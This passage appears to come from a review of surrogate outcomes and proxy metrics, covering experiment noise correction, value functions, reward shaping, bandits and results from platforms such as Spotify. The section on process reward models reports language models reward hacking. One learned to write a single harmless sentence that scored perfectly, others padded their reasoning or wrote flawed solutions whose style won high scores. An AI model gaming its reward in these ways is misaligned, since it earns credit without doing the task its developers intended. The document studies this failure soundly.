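Experiment splitting needs no extra users. The analyst randomly divides the people in each experiment into two halves, estimates the effect on S from one half and the effect on Y from the other, and runs the regression on these estimates. The halves contain different people, so their errors are independent. In the example, the covariance falls from 0.8 to zero, and the slope also falls to zero.

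Splitting alone still understates a real relation. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full sample, so if the full-sample noise variance equals the variance of the true effects, a true slope of 1 would appear as 1 / (1 + 2), or a third. The analyst can fix this by replacing the variance within one half, as the divisor, with the covariance between the two halves' estimates of the effect on S, which contains no noise. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) takes splitting to its limit with the jackknife, which pairs each user's data with an estimate from everyone else in the experiment, so that no user's noise appears on both sides.

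Explicit noise correction instead estimates the noise and subtracts it. A platform has data on millions of users, so it can measure precisely how S and Y vary together between people. In the example, the correction would subtract 0.8 from the covariance and 1 from the variance, giving (0.8 − 0.8) / (2 − 1) = 0. Bibaut and colleagues show that with enough experiments such methods recover the true covariances, even if each experiment is weak.

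If the actions affect Y only through S, multiplying a new action's effect on S by the corrected slope gives an unbiased estimate of its effect on Y. If some actions also affect Y directly, the slope captures only the part of the effect that passes through S, and only if the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on S. Tutoring programmes would violate this condition if those that taught the most maths also taught the most punctuality.

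### When correction makes the choice worse

A better estimate of the slope does not always lead to a better choice of proxy. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. The candidates whose noise was most strongly correlated with the outcome's noise also tended to be those whose treatment effects agreed best with the effects on the outcome, when compared on separate halves of the customers (rank correlation 0.65).

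His explanation starts with two candidate proxies whose true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Their noise covariances are 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values but narrows the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. To rank the two as reliably as before, the platform would need an estimate four times as precise, which requires sixteen times as many experiments.

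In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method picked the better of two candidates 82% of the time. The most aggressive correction did so 64% of the time, and a mild one that adjusted only for the noise variance in S did so 85% of the time. When Provenzano removed the correlation between the noises from the simulated data, the uncorrected method's rate fell to 60%, lower than all but one of the corrections.

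Provenzano's result comes from one company, where only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the outcome was real. The methods ranked in the same order on real held-out experiments as in the simulations, but no single difference between them was statistically significant. Other platforms may well be in the opposite position, where the shared noise favours the wrong proxy and removing it should help. Bibaut and colleagues have in mind clickbait, which raises clicks and lowers purchases even though people who click more also buy more. Provenzano recommends that each platform check its own past experiments, which takes one extra pass over the customer data.

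### Scoring decisions instead of estimates

A platform can also test the rule it intends to follow, such as "launch if S rises significantly", without estimating the slope. In each past experiment, it applies the rule to one group of users and measures the effect on Y in a different group. The rule's total benefit is the sum of the effects of everything it would have launched, and the platform chooses the rule with the highest total. Researchers at Netflix developed this kind of cross-validation. The two groups must be separate. When Provenzano used the same customers for both steps, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

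A decision rule can be right more often than another and still produce less total benefit. Suppose one rule makes the wrong choice in 5 of 100 tests, and each error loses 1 point of Y. Another makes the wrong choice in 20 of the tests, but the options in those tests are so close that each error loses only 0.05 points. The first rule loses 5 points in total, and the second loses 1.

In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions based on two-week results agreed with those based on two-month results 95% of the time. If the two-month results had supported launching only 10 of the 200 changes, a rule of never launching anything would have matched them just as often. And if the same users were measured both times, chance differences between the test groups at two weeks would partly persist at two months and raise the agreement. The 95% figure is good evidence that waiting six more weeks would seldom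 have changed Netflix's decisions, but it doesn't show that the two-week estimates were the right size.

Netflix used the simplest possible proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate. If the outcome is average daily use over six months, for example, the first week's use is already part of it. Workshop participants broadly agreed that autosurrogates are hard to improve on. At Netflix, an elaborate index could have done better on only the remaining 5% of decisions. Participants also preferred simple proxies because managers want to know why a number moved and lose trust in an index that nobody can explain.

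The early version of a metric works badly in a few situations. A travel site whose customers book one holiday a year has almost no early bookings to count, so it needs other signs of intent. A metric such as monthly active users has no obvious one-week equivalent. Early revenue can be misleading when a change raises revenue but lowers engagement, and any early measurement of a completely new product can be misleading too.

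### Learning from experiments or from records

Few platforms have enough long experiments to learn an index from them. An analyst needs at least as many experiments as the index has components, and usually far more. Provenzano found only three published archives whose size he could verify, with between 123 and 307 experiments each. For a typical candidate, his own archive of 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally precise ones, because a few experiments dominated the fit.

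The alternative is to learn the index from ordinary user records, which are plentiful but confounded. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora randomly varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers compared the results with estimates from observational methods, including methods with detailed controls and repeated measurements of the same listeners. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong.

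Records of ordinary outcomes can also be a poor guide to how an effect will develop. A fall in food delivery orders after a holiday, for example, is weak evidence about whether the effect of a new app design will fade. In data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, *Many Hands Make Light Work* found that treatment effects and ordinary outcome levels followed clearly different trends over time. Its method therefore predicts an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days, using only past experiments with similar early effects.

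The workshop's participants preferred proxies learned from experiments wherever possible, but they did not dismiss other proxies, since a biased index can still lead to the right launch decisions. This is hard to confirm for a particular index because most platforms have too few long experiments to reveal its failures.

### Where the evidence stops

A proxy is safest to use for actions similar to those it was validated on. Participants in the workshop warned that an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. At DoorDash, the 50 experiments with the most similar early effects followed a detectably different relation from the rest for about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics. The same problem arises in cancer research, where *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* recommends validating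 a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment.

A surrogate may be more reliable for some patients than for others, even when the drugs are the same. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* (2025) pooled 20 lung cancer trials and found a trial-level R² of 0.77 for men and 0.31 for women. But the trials included 7,528 men and only 3,008 women, so the women's results were noisier, and noise alone can lower R². The confidence intervals overlap slightly. Progression-free survival may be a worse surrogate for women, or the trials may have enrolled too few women to tell.

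Long experiments are also a selected set, because teams stop changes with very large early effects, especially bad ones. The graph therefore has few dots on its negative side, and using the line there assumes that the proxy works equally well for harm and benefit. A new change with a very large early effect may lie beyond every dot on the graph, where using the line assumes that it stays straight.

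The relation between a proxy and the delayed outcome can also become outdated. Notifications and the users who receive them have changed over the past five years. Many long experiments don't test one fixed change, because engineers keep improving the new version during the test and its algorithms keep learning from new data. A permanent change also keeps affecting users after the early measurement, in ways that measurement can't capture.

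A platform can check whether its index has become outdated without rebuilding its archive of experiments. Learning a new index takes many long experiments, but Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even one or a few can help test an existing index. The most informative experiments would be recent, would test the same kind of change the platform is now deciding on, and would continue even if the early results looked bad.

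## Value functions and rewards for intermediate states

A school that gives pupils a tutor and then waits to see what they earn as adults takes one action, but many optimisers take a long series of actions before the outcome arrives. A tutor plans a new lesson every week, and a chess program may make forty moves before it wins or loses. The loss alone doesn't show which move was the mistake.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with this problem. At each step t, a program called an agent observes a state, S_t, and takes an action, A_t. It then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. By trying different actions, it searches for the policy that yields the most total reward, and this total is now the delayed outcome, Y. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 at every other step, so the agent receives no reward before the last move.

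### States that make the past irrelevant

A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that matters for the future:

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, all earlier states and actions) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

A photograph of a chessboard is almost a Markov state. It shows where the pieces are, but not whether the king has moved, which affects whether the player may still castle. Once we add this and a few similar facts, how the pieces got there no longer matters for the rest of the game.

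Suppose that rewards depend only on the current step and that the policy looks only at the current state. Applying the condition at every step until the end gives

P(Y | S_t, A_0, …, A_{t−1}) = P(Y | S_t),

where Y counts the rewards still to come. This is surrogacy, with all the agent's earlier actions in place of a single A. The Markov condition is stricter than surrogacy because the state has to predict the next state as well as the outcome. In return, every state along the way is a valid surrogate for everything the agent did before it.

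A Markov model also allows an action to keep having effects after the early measurement. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) describes the failure to allow for this as a key limitation of ordinary surrogate methods. According to *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024), short-run data are enough to estimate long-run reward if we can learn from them how states follow one another and what reward each step brings.

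Suppose that in a two-week experiment, 80% of active users on the old version of a platform are still active a week later, and 10% of inactive users come back. On the new version, the figures are 90% and 10%. If these rates never change, the share of active users will settle at a third on the old version and half on the new one, so two weeks of data are enough to predict next year's result.

The effect of Pinterest's badges faded, presumably because users' behaviour also depended on how new the badges were. This calculation would have missed that decline. The platform could add the badges' age to the state, but a two-week experiment provides no data on users whose badges are forty weeks old.

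### The value of a state

The value of a state is the average outcome for an agent that starts there and then follows a policy π:

V^π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, then follow π].

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the value is the expected outcome from that state.

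If the state is Markov, its value is the ideal proxy. For any first action a that brings no immediate reward, and without discounting,

E[Y | A = a] = E[V^π(S₁) | A = a].

The action that leads to the highest average value therefore also leads to the highest average outcome. The programme described earlier, which raised the average score but halved the graduation rate, would also have halved the average value. A surrogate index is an attempt to estimate these values from records.

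The value of a state depends entirely on what happens next. Suppose a primary school has time to make its pupils strong in either algebra or reading, and their later earnings depend on which classes the secondary schools offer.

| Pupil at eleven | Earnings if secondary schools offer advanced maths | Earnings if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in algebra | 30 | 22 |
| Strong in reading | 26 | 26 |

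If the secondary schools drop advanced maths, the primary school should switch from algebra to reading, even though nothing about its own pupils or lessons has changed. An index learned from older records would still give algebra the higher score.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's value estimates go out of date as its policy improves. In chess, giving up a bishop to attack the king may lose the game for a beginner but win it for an expert who knows how to continue. The agent therefore has to estimate values under its current policy, shift towards actions that lead to better states, and estimate the values again. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) distinguishes this problem from the usual surrogate problem because the policy continues to influence states and rewards after the short observation window.

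### Learning values before outcomes arrive

The obvious way to estimate a state's value is to wait for the outcomes of everyone who passed through it and take the average. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead, with the estimated value of the next state standing in for the outcome:

V(s) ← V(s) + η × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s′ is the next state, R is the reward on the way to it, and η sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose a school estimates later earnings at 24 units for an average reader aged ten and at 30 for a strong reader aged eleven. One average reader aged ten becomes a strong reader by age eleven. With η = 0.1, no reward during the year and no discounting, the estimate for average readers aged ten rises to 24 + 0.1 × (30 − 24) = 24.6, nineteen years before this pupil turns thirty.

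The figure of 30 units still needs a source. Real outcomes enter the calculation at the last step, and repeated updates carry that information back to earlier states. If nobody has turned thirty yet, the updates only make the school's guesses consistent with one another.

Temporal-difference learning also uses data more efficiently. If three pupils reached a state through a new programme and a thousand others reached it by different routes, the method estimates the state's value from all their outcomes, which is far more precise than averaging three. As with a surrogate index, this gain depends on an assumption, here that the state is Markov. If the programme also taught punctuality and the state doesn't record it, the other pupils' outcomes will be poor predictors of how the three will do.

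### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. With a hundred actions, it will be 2.51.

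This can lead to bad choices. If the agent also has an action that is truly worth 1, and has tried it so often that its estimated value is exact, at least one of the ten worthless actions will look better than it 82% of the time.

Temporal-difference learning can make the problem worse. Q-learning, a common version, estimates the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and moves that estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose every state offers ten worthless actions, and each estimate has a new, independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, the highest estimate will on average be 1.54 too high in the last state and about 7.7 too high four steps earlier.

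An agent that keeps acting will correct many of these errors, because it tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from old records can't do this, and its estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the records. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by learning two sets of estimates from different data, then using one to choose the action and the other to value it. Provenzano's separate groups of customers at Zalando served the same purpose.

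### Bonuses for progress

An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a distant reward and so have nothing to learn from. Designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it moved towards the goal and losing nothing when it moved away.

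Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 and every other move earns −1, with no discounting.

| Bonus | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 for each step forward, −3 for each step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

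If an agent receives a bonus for moving forward and no deduction for moving back, it gains 1 point per round trip, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than riding straight to the goal. If the bonus is deducted for each step back, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before the bonus was added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to each move from s to s′:

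F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T moves, the total is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

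In a task that ends, the final potential doesn't shrink to zero on its own. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the usual solution is to set it to zero at every ending. Suppose a chess agent's potential is the number of pieces by which it leads. Setting the potential to zero when the game ends takes back the agent's bonuses for captured pieces. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by capturing pieces in a game it goes on to lose.

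Ng and colleagues also proved that only bonuses of this form are safe in every task. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, any other bonus makes every optimal policy wrong in at least one task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's example, a bonus of 1 for each step forward would be safe because a round trip would still lose 1 point, but it would cause endless loops if moves were free. A designer who knows enough about the task can therefore use other bonuses, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

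The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential as its value estimates. Choosing a potential therefore amounts to making an initial guess at the value function, and a bad guess can misdirect the agent for a long time. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

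The best potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The four positions in Klassen's row have values of 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as potentials, every step forward earns 0 and every step back earns −2, so the agent learns at once whether a move was a mistake. A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough approximation of them. Ng and colleagues built potentials from the distance to the goal and from the number of subgoals already reached.

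Shaping is much safer than replacing the outcome with a proxy, because even a poor proxy leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the real reward still arrives during training. A school that pays tutors for gains in test scores and never looks at students' later earnings doesn't meet this condition. Deducting money when scores fall would stop tutors from profiting when a score drops and then recovers, but they could still earn bonuses by teaching test tricks.

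### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

Language models that solve maths problems write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A final-answer reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A process reward model is a second model that scores each intermediate step, and developers can use its scores as rewards in training.

The scores that process reward models give to reasoning steps can mean different things. One model may estimate the probability that a step is correct, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Another may estimate the probability that the final answer will be right, given the reasoning so far, which makes it a value function. These estimates can differ. "Let x be the number of apples" is a correct step, but it may bring the solution no closer. And a model that often catches its own mistakes may still have a good chance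 of reaching the right answer after a wrong step.

Developers can estimate the chance of success from a half-finished solution by having a language model complete it many times. If 12 of 16 completions are right, the estimate is 0.75. The estimate depends on the model, since a stronger one might get all 16 right. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this approach doesn't suit robots, because researchers can't put a robot back into the same situation at will.

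Adding up step scores can bring back the problem of the circling bicycle. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution totals 4.5 and a twenty-step solution totals 18, so a model can increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can produce needlessly long reasoning unless developers combine it with constraints on the whole answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that summing is a primary cause of reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing what its developers intended. Using the lowest future step score instead of the sum substantially reduced reward hacking.

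According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason by rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. It avoided learned reward models because its developers had observed that these models, whether they score steps or answers, are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had tried process rewards early on but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

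R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that used no step rewards. Step rewards are therefore not essential for large gains, at least when a program can check the answers. But this result doesn't show whether good step rewards would have produced the same gains with less training.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on AIME problems, using two process reward models in separate runs. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen's model is designed to find the first error, and they used its lowest step score.

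| Process reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

When the Qwen model scored the steps, the language model learned to write only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so no step scored badly. Taking the lowest step score prevents a model from increasing its reward by padding, but the model can still score well without doing any of the problem.

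When trained with the Skywork model, the language model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording, but accuracy stayed so low that we shouldn't assume it reflected better reasoning.

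The researchers had also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This attack failed completely against the Qwen model, but ordinary training still defeated that model. A developer using the attack as a safety test would therefore have approved the wrong model.

The experiment was a harsh test because the problems were probably too hard for such a small model to make much progress. But final-answer rewards also provide the least information on hard problems. In DeepSeek's method, the language model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, all 16 answers will be wrong only 3% of the time, but if it has a 1% chance, they will all be wrong 85% of the time. When they are all wrong, a nearly correct answer gets the same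 accuracy reward as a nonsensical one.

Recent work tries to add step scores while keeping the reliability of checked answers. *ConsensusBench* (2026) uses rules to give wrong attempts different scores instead of scoring them all zero. *VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with a program that verifies the final answer, on the grounds that learned step scores can be biased but provide frequent feedback between the reliable, sparse checks of answers.

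The shaping theorem suggests another way to combine step scores with the final-answer reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes using partial credit for reasoning steps as a potential and argues that the theorem makes process reward models a principled source of rewards. This is true only if developers reward the change in potential, set the potential to zero at the end and keep the final-answer reward. The theorem does not cover adding raw step scores to the reward.

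Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.3 and then moves to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Without discounting, the bonuses are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, followed by −0.8 when the solution ends, for a sum of −0.3. A correct answer worth 1 point therefore gets a total of 0.7 and a wrong one gets −0.3, whatever the intermediate estimates were. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all have the same total, so the bonuses can help only if the training method credits each step with the change that immediately follows it.

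Whichever form developers choose, they have to update the estimates as the model improves. A process reward model trained on a weaker model's completions will underestimate partial solutions that the improved model can finish, and its training data may not include the improved model's kinds of reasoning.

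## Learning while outcomes are still pending

A school system that hires a tutoring company every year will make about twenty choices before pupils' earnings (Y) show whether the first was a good one. Until then it can judge its choices only by test scores (S), and it may repeat a bad choice many times.

Researchers study learning while outcomes are pending as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the result of the action it took. The learner's regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had taken the single best action every time.

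### When early states help

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) works out when seeing the intermediate state S without delay reduces regret. In its model, a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. The action leads immediately to one of N states, and the learner sees the resulting loss, between 0 and 1, d rounds later. The model assumes that the action affects the loss only through the state, so surrogacy holds.

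The results depend on whether the relation from state to loss is stable, meaning that each state's average loss stays the same, or adversarial, meaning that an opponent may set different losses in every round. The last column of the table gives values for 10 actions, 5 states, a delay of 1,000 rounds and 100,000 rounds in total, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Relation from state to loss | Regret grows like | Example |
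|---|---|---|
| Stable | √((K + min(N, d)) × T) | √(15 × 100,000) ≈ 1,200 |
| Adversarial | √((K + d) × T) | √(1,010 × 100,000) ≈ 10,000 |

A regret of 10,000 means losing 0.1 more per round than the best action would, and a regret of 1,200 means losing 0.012 more. A learner that never sees the intermediate states also has the larger rate. The states therefore help if the relation is stable and there are fewer states than rounds of delay, but they don't help against an adversary. These are worst-case rates, so the states may still be useful when the relation merely drifts.

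The rates are the same whether the link from action to state is stable or adversarial, because the learner sees the state at once. If a tutoring company starts teaching badly, its pupils' scores fall the next summer, and a school that knows how scores relate to later earnings can respond immediately. But if employers stop valuing what the test measures, scores do not fall, and the school finds out only when it sees the pupils' earnings.

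Esposito and colleagues prove the adversarial case using two states. One action always leads to the first state, and all the others always lead to the second. Knowing this doesn't help the learner, because seeing the state only confirms which kind of action it took. The learner needs to know each state's current loss, but its newest information is 1,000 rounds old.

Regret can be higher, though, if an adversary controls the changing link from action to state. It must then be at least about (d + 1)√N, again ignoring constants. That is about 2,240 in the example, more than the 1,200 in the table. The adversary can keep introducing states that the learner hasn't met before, and each time the learner must wait 1,000 rounds to find out the new state's loss. This lower bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it would still be about 2,240, while the rate in the table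 would give about 3,900.

Esposito and colleagues' MetaBIO algorithm takes advantage of a stable relation and runs on top of an ordinary bandit algorithm. For each state, it first collects as many losses as there are rounds of delay, which is 1,000 in the example. After that, whenever the state appears, it immediately passes the ordinary algorithm an estimate of the state's average loss instead of waiting for the real loss. In the example, it has to wait for the real loss in at most 10,000 of the 100,000 rounds.

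In simulations with 3 states and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same bandit algorithm without the states. The advantage shrank as the number of states rose. With 14 states and a delay of only 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm that didn't use the states.

Adding measures can make surrogacy more plausible, but it also multiplies the number of possible states, so the learner may rarely see the same one twice. A regression eases this problem by assuming that similar states have similar outcomes, which the bandit model does not assume.

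Vernade, György and Mann (2020) give an example of a link that might be stable in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*. As books on an online service go in and out of fashion, the chance that a user downloads a given book changes, but they assume that the chance of a user reading a downloaded book stays the same. That assumption would fail if the service began to favour books with misleading covers to get more downloads.

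### Forecasting podcast listening at Spotify

The audio service Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, and measures this by the number of days on which a user listens in the two months after discovering a show. Waiting two months to judge each new show would be too slow. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a system that learns from each day of listening as it comes in:

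1. From older shows, the system learns how often users typically listen on each day after discovering a show, how much shows differ, and how listening on early days relates to listening on later ones.
2. A new show starts with the forecast for an average show.
3. Every day, the system checks which of the show's new users came back, and revises its forecast for the whole period, including the days that haven't happened yet.
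4. It adds up the daily forecasts to predict total listening, and calculates how uncertain the prediction is.
5. For each recommendation, it draws a random value from every show's range of likely totals and recommends the show with the highest draw.

The last step is called Thompson sampling. A clearly poor show almost never gets a high draw, but a show with an uncertain forecast sometimes does, so the system tries it and learns more.

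Suppose that users of older shows listened on an average of 1 day in the first week and 3.5 days in total. Among those shows, each extra day in the first week was associated with 5 more days in total. Users of a new show listen on an average of 1.4 days in their first week. If that average were exact, the forecast would be 3.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.5 days. But with only 25 users, some of the extra 0.4 is probably luck. If luck adds as much variance as the real differences between shows, the system counts only half of the 0.4 and forecasts 4.5 days. With 100 users, luck adds only a quarter as much variance as the real differences, and the forecast rises to 5.1 days.

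McDonald and colleagues found that, with enough users, listening in the first eight days would explain half of the variation between shows in long-run listening, and listening in the first month would explain 95%. They then used real listening records to simulate 180 days of recommendations from 200 new shows, and compared four learners that all used Thompson sampling.

| Learner | What it learns from | Result |
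|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Complete totals only | Chose blindly for about 60 days |
| Day-two proxy | Whether users return the next day | Kept pace with the impatient bandit for a month, then stopped improving |
| Impatient bandit | Each day's listening as it arrives | Came close to the oracle |
| Oracle | Complete totals at once, which is impossible in practice | Lowest regret |

The day-two learner quickly settled on a few shows that were good at bringing people back the next day but weren't the best over two months. More data could not correct this, because the learner used only data from the first two days.

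In a second paper, *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) tried a harder version in which a new show replaced the oldest of 60 every day. The impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either the delayed or the day-two learner. Waiting for complete totals was nearly useless because each show left the list at about the time its first totals came in.

They also tested how much the system depends on data from the older shows. When it started without that data, it did about as badly as the delayed learner. The first days of data are therefore useful only if the system has already learned what early listening usually leads to. This again requires comparability, meaning that new shows must follow roughly the same pattern as old ones.

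Surrogacy is less of a problem for Spotify than for a school, because Spotify's daily observations add up to the delayed outcome, whereas test scores are not a component of earnings. McDonald and colleagues note that if the goal were not built from the daily observations, the system would rely on a surrogate index, with the usual assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the system's regret. It equals the limit for a learner that waits for complete totals, multiplied by e^(−V), plus a small rounding error. V, the "value of progressive feedback", measures how much the early data could reduce uncertainty about a show's long-run average. In their model, e^(−V) is the standard deviation that remains with the early data divided by the one that remains without them. If early listening halves the uncertainty, for example, the limit on regret also halves. V is zero when early listening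 doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the system then has no advantage. A platform can estimate V from past data before it builds anything, which lets it compare candidate signals.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users, changing the order of shows on a home-page shelf of podcasts that the user had not tried. Both versions scored each show by multiplying the chance that the user would try it by the expected number of days they would then listen. The control version estimated those days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave every newer show the same default. The new version also used the incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and Spotify now uses the method for podcast recommendations.

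The version in the A/B test always ranked shows by their current scores, with no random draws to explore uncertain ones. The test is therefore good evidence for the forecasts, but the evidence for combining them with Thompson sampling comes from the simulations.

### Choosing who gets the treatment

The same early data can also help decide who should get a treatment. For example, *The Boston Globe* offers discounts to keep subscribers from cancelling. A discount is wasted on someone who would have stayed anyway, and it takes the newspaper a long time to find out whether the others have stayed.

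In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that gave discounts to randomly chosen subscribers. They built a surrogate index from early behaviour, such as how many articles people read, and searched for the discount rule with the best predicted result. They used data from a second experiment to learn a new rule in the same way.

Sigerson and colleagues report that learning from the index gave results similar to learning from the true long-term outcomes, but the comparison had low statistical power and could easily have missed a real difference. Low power is common when comparing two targeting rules, because only the people they treat differently provide evidence about which is better. If two rules disagree about one subscriber in ten, and the right choice is worth $30 for each of those people, the rules differ by only $3 per subscriber on average.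 The study shows that the method is practical and found no sign of serious harm, but it doesn't establish that the index is as good as the real outcome.

Targeting also asks more of a proxy than a decision about everyone at once. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show that a proxy can have the right sign for every person and still choose the wrong people. Suppose tutoring has these effects on two equally large groups of pupils:

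| | Gain in score | Gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Younger pupils | 3 | 3 |
| Older pupils | 5 | 1 |

If the school can tutor everyone, going by scores leads to the right decision, because both groups benefit. If it can tutor only half, going by scores means tutoring the older pupils, which raises average earnings across the school by 0.5. Tutoring the younger pupils would raise them by 1.5, and even choosing pupils at random would raise them by 1.

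Xu and colleagues propose judging a proxy by the results of the rule it produces. Surrogate regret is the loss compared with the best rule, here 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Surrogate gain is the improvement over treating nobody, here 0.5. Surrogate efficiency compares the rule with random assignment, and in this example the rule does worse. An analyst can estimate all three even if S and Y come from separate datasets, as long as both datasets record who was treated. A school would therefore need a finished trial with earnings data, as it would for any check against past experiments.

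### Adapting an experiment to a surrogate index

Some adaptive experiments aim for a precise estimate rather than low regret. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (Kawato, 2026) considers a shop that wants to know whether a coupon makes new customers buy more over the long run. The shop builds a surrogate index from old customer records, then uses results from earlier participants to decide whom to recruit next and with what probability to give each person the coupon.

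Putting more people in the group whose results vary more generally makes the estimated effect more precise. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 30 among customers with a coupon and 10 among those without. If n customers take part and half get the coupon, the estimated effect has a variance of 900/(0.5n) + 100/(0.5n) = 2,000/n. If three quarters get it, the variance falls to 900/(0.75n) + 100/(0.25n) = 1,600/n.

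A shop that chose the split using only immediate purchases could make its long-term estimate less precise. If immediate purchases vary three times as much among customers without a coupon as among those with one, the same principle would give the coupon to only a quarter of customers. The variance of the long-term estimate would then be about 3,700/n, nearly twice as large as with an equal split.

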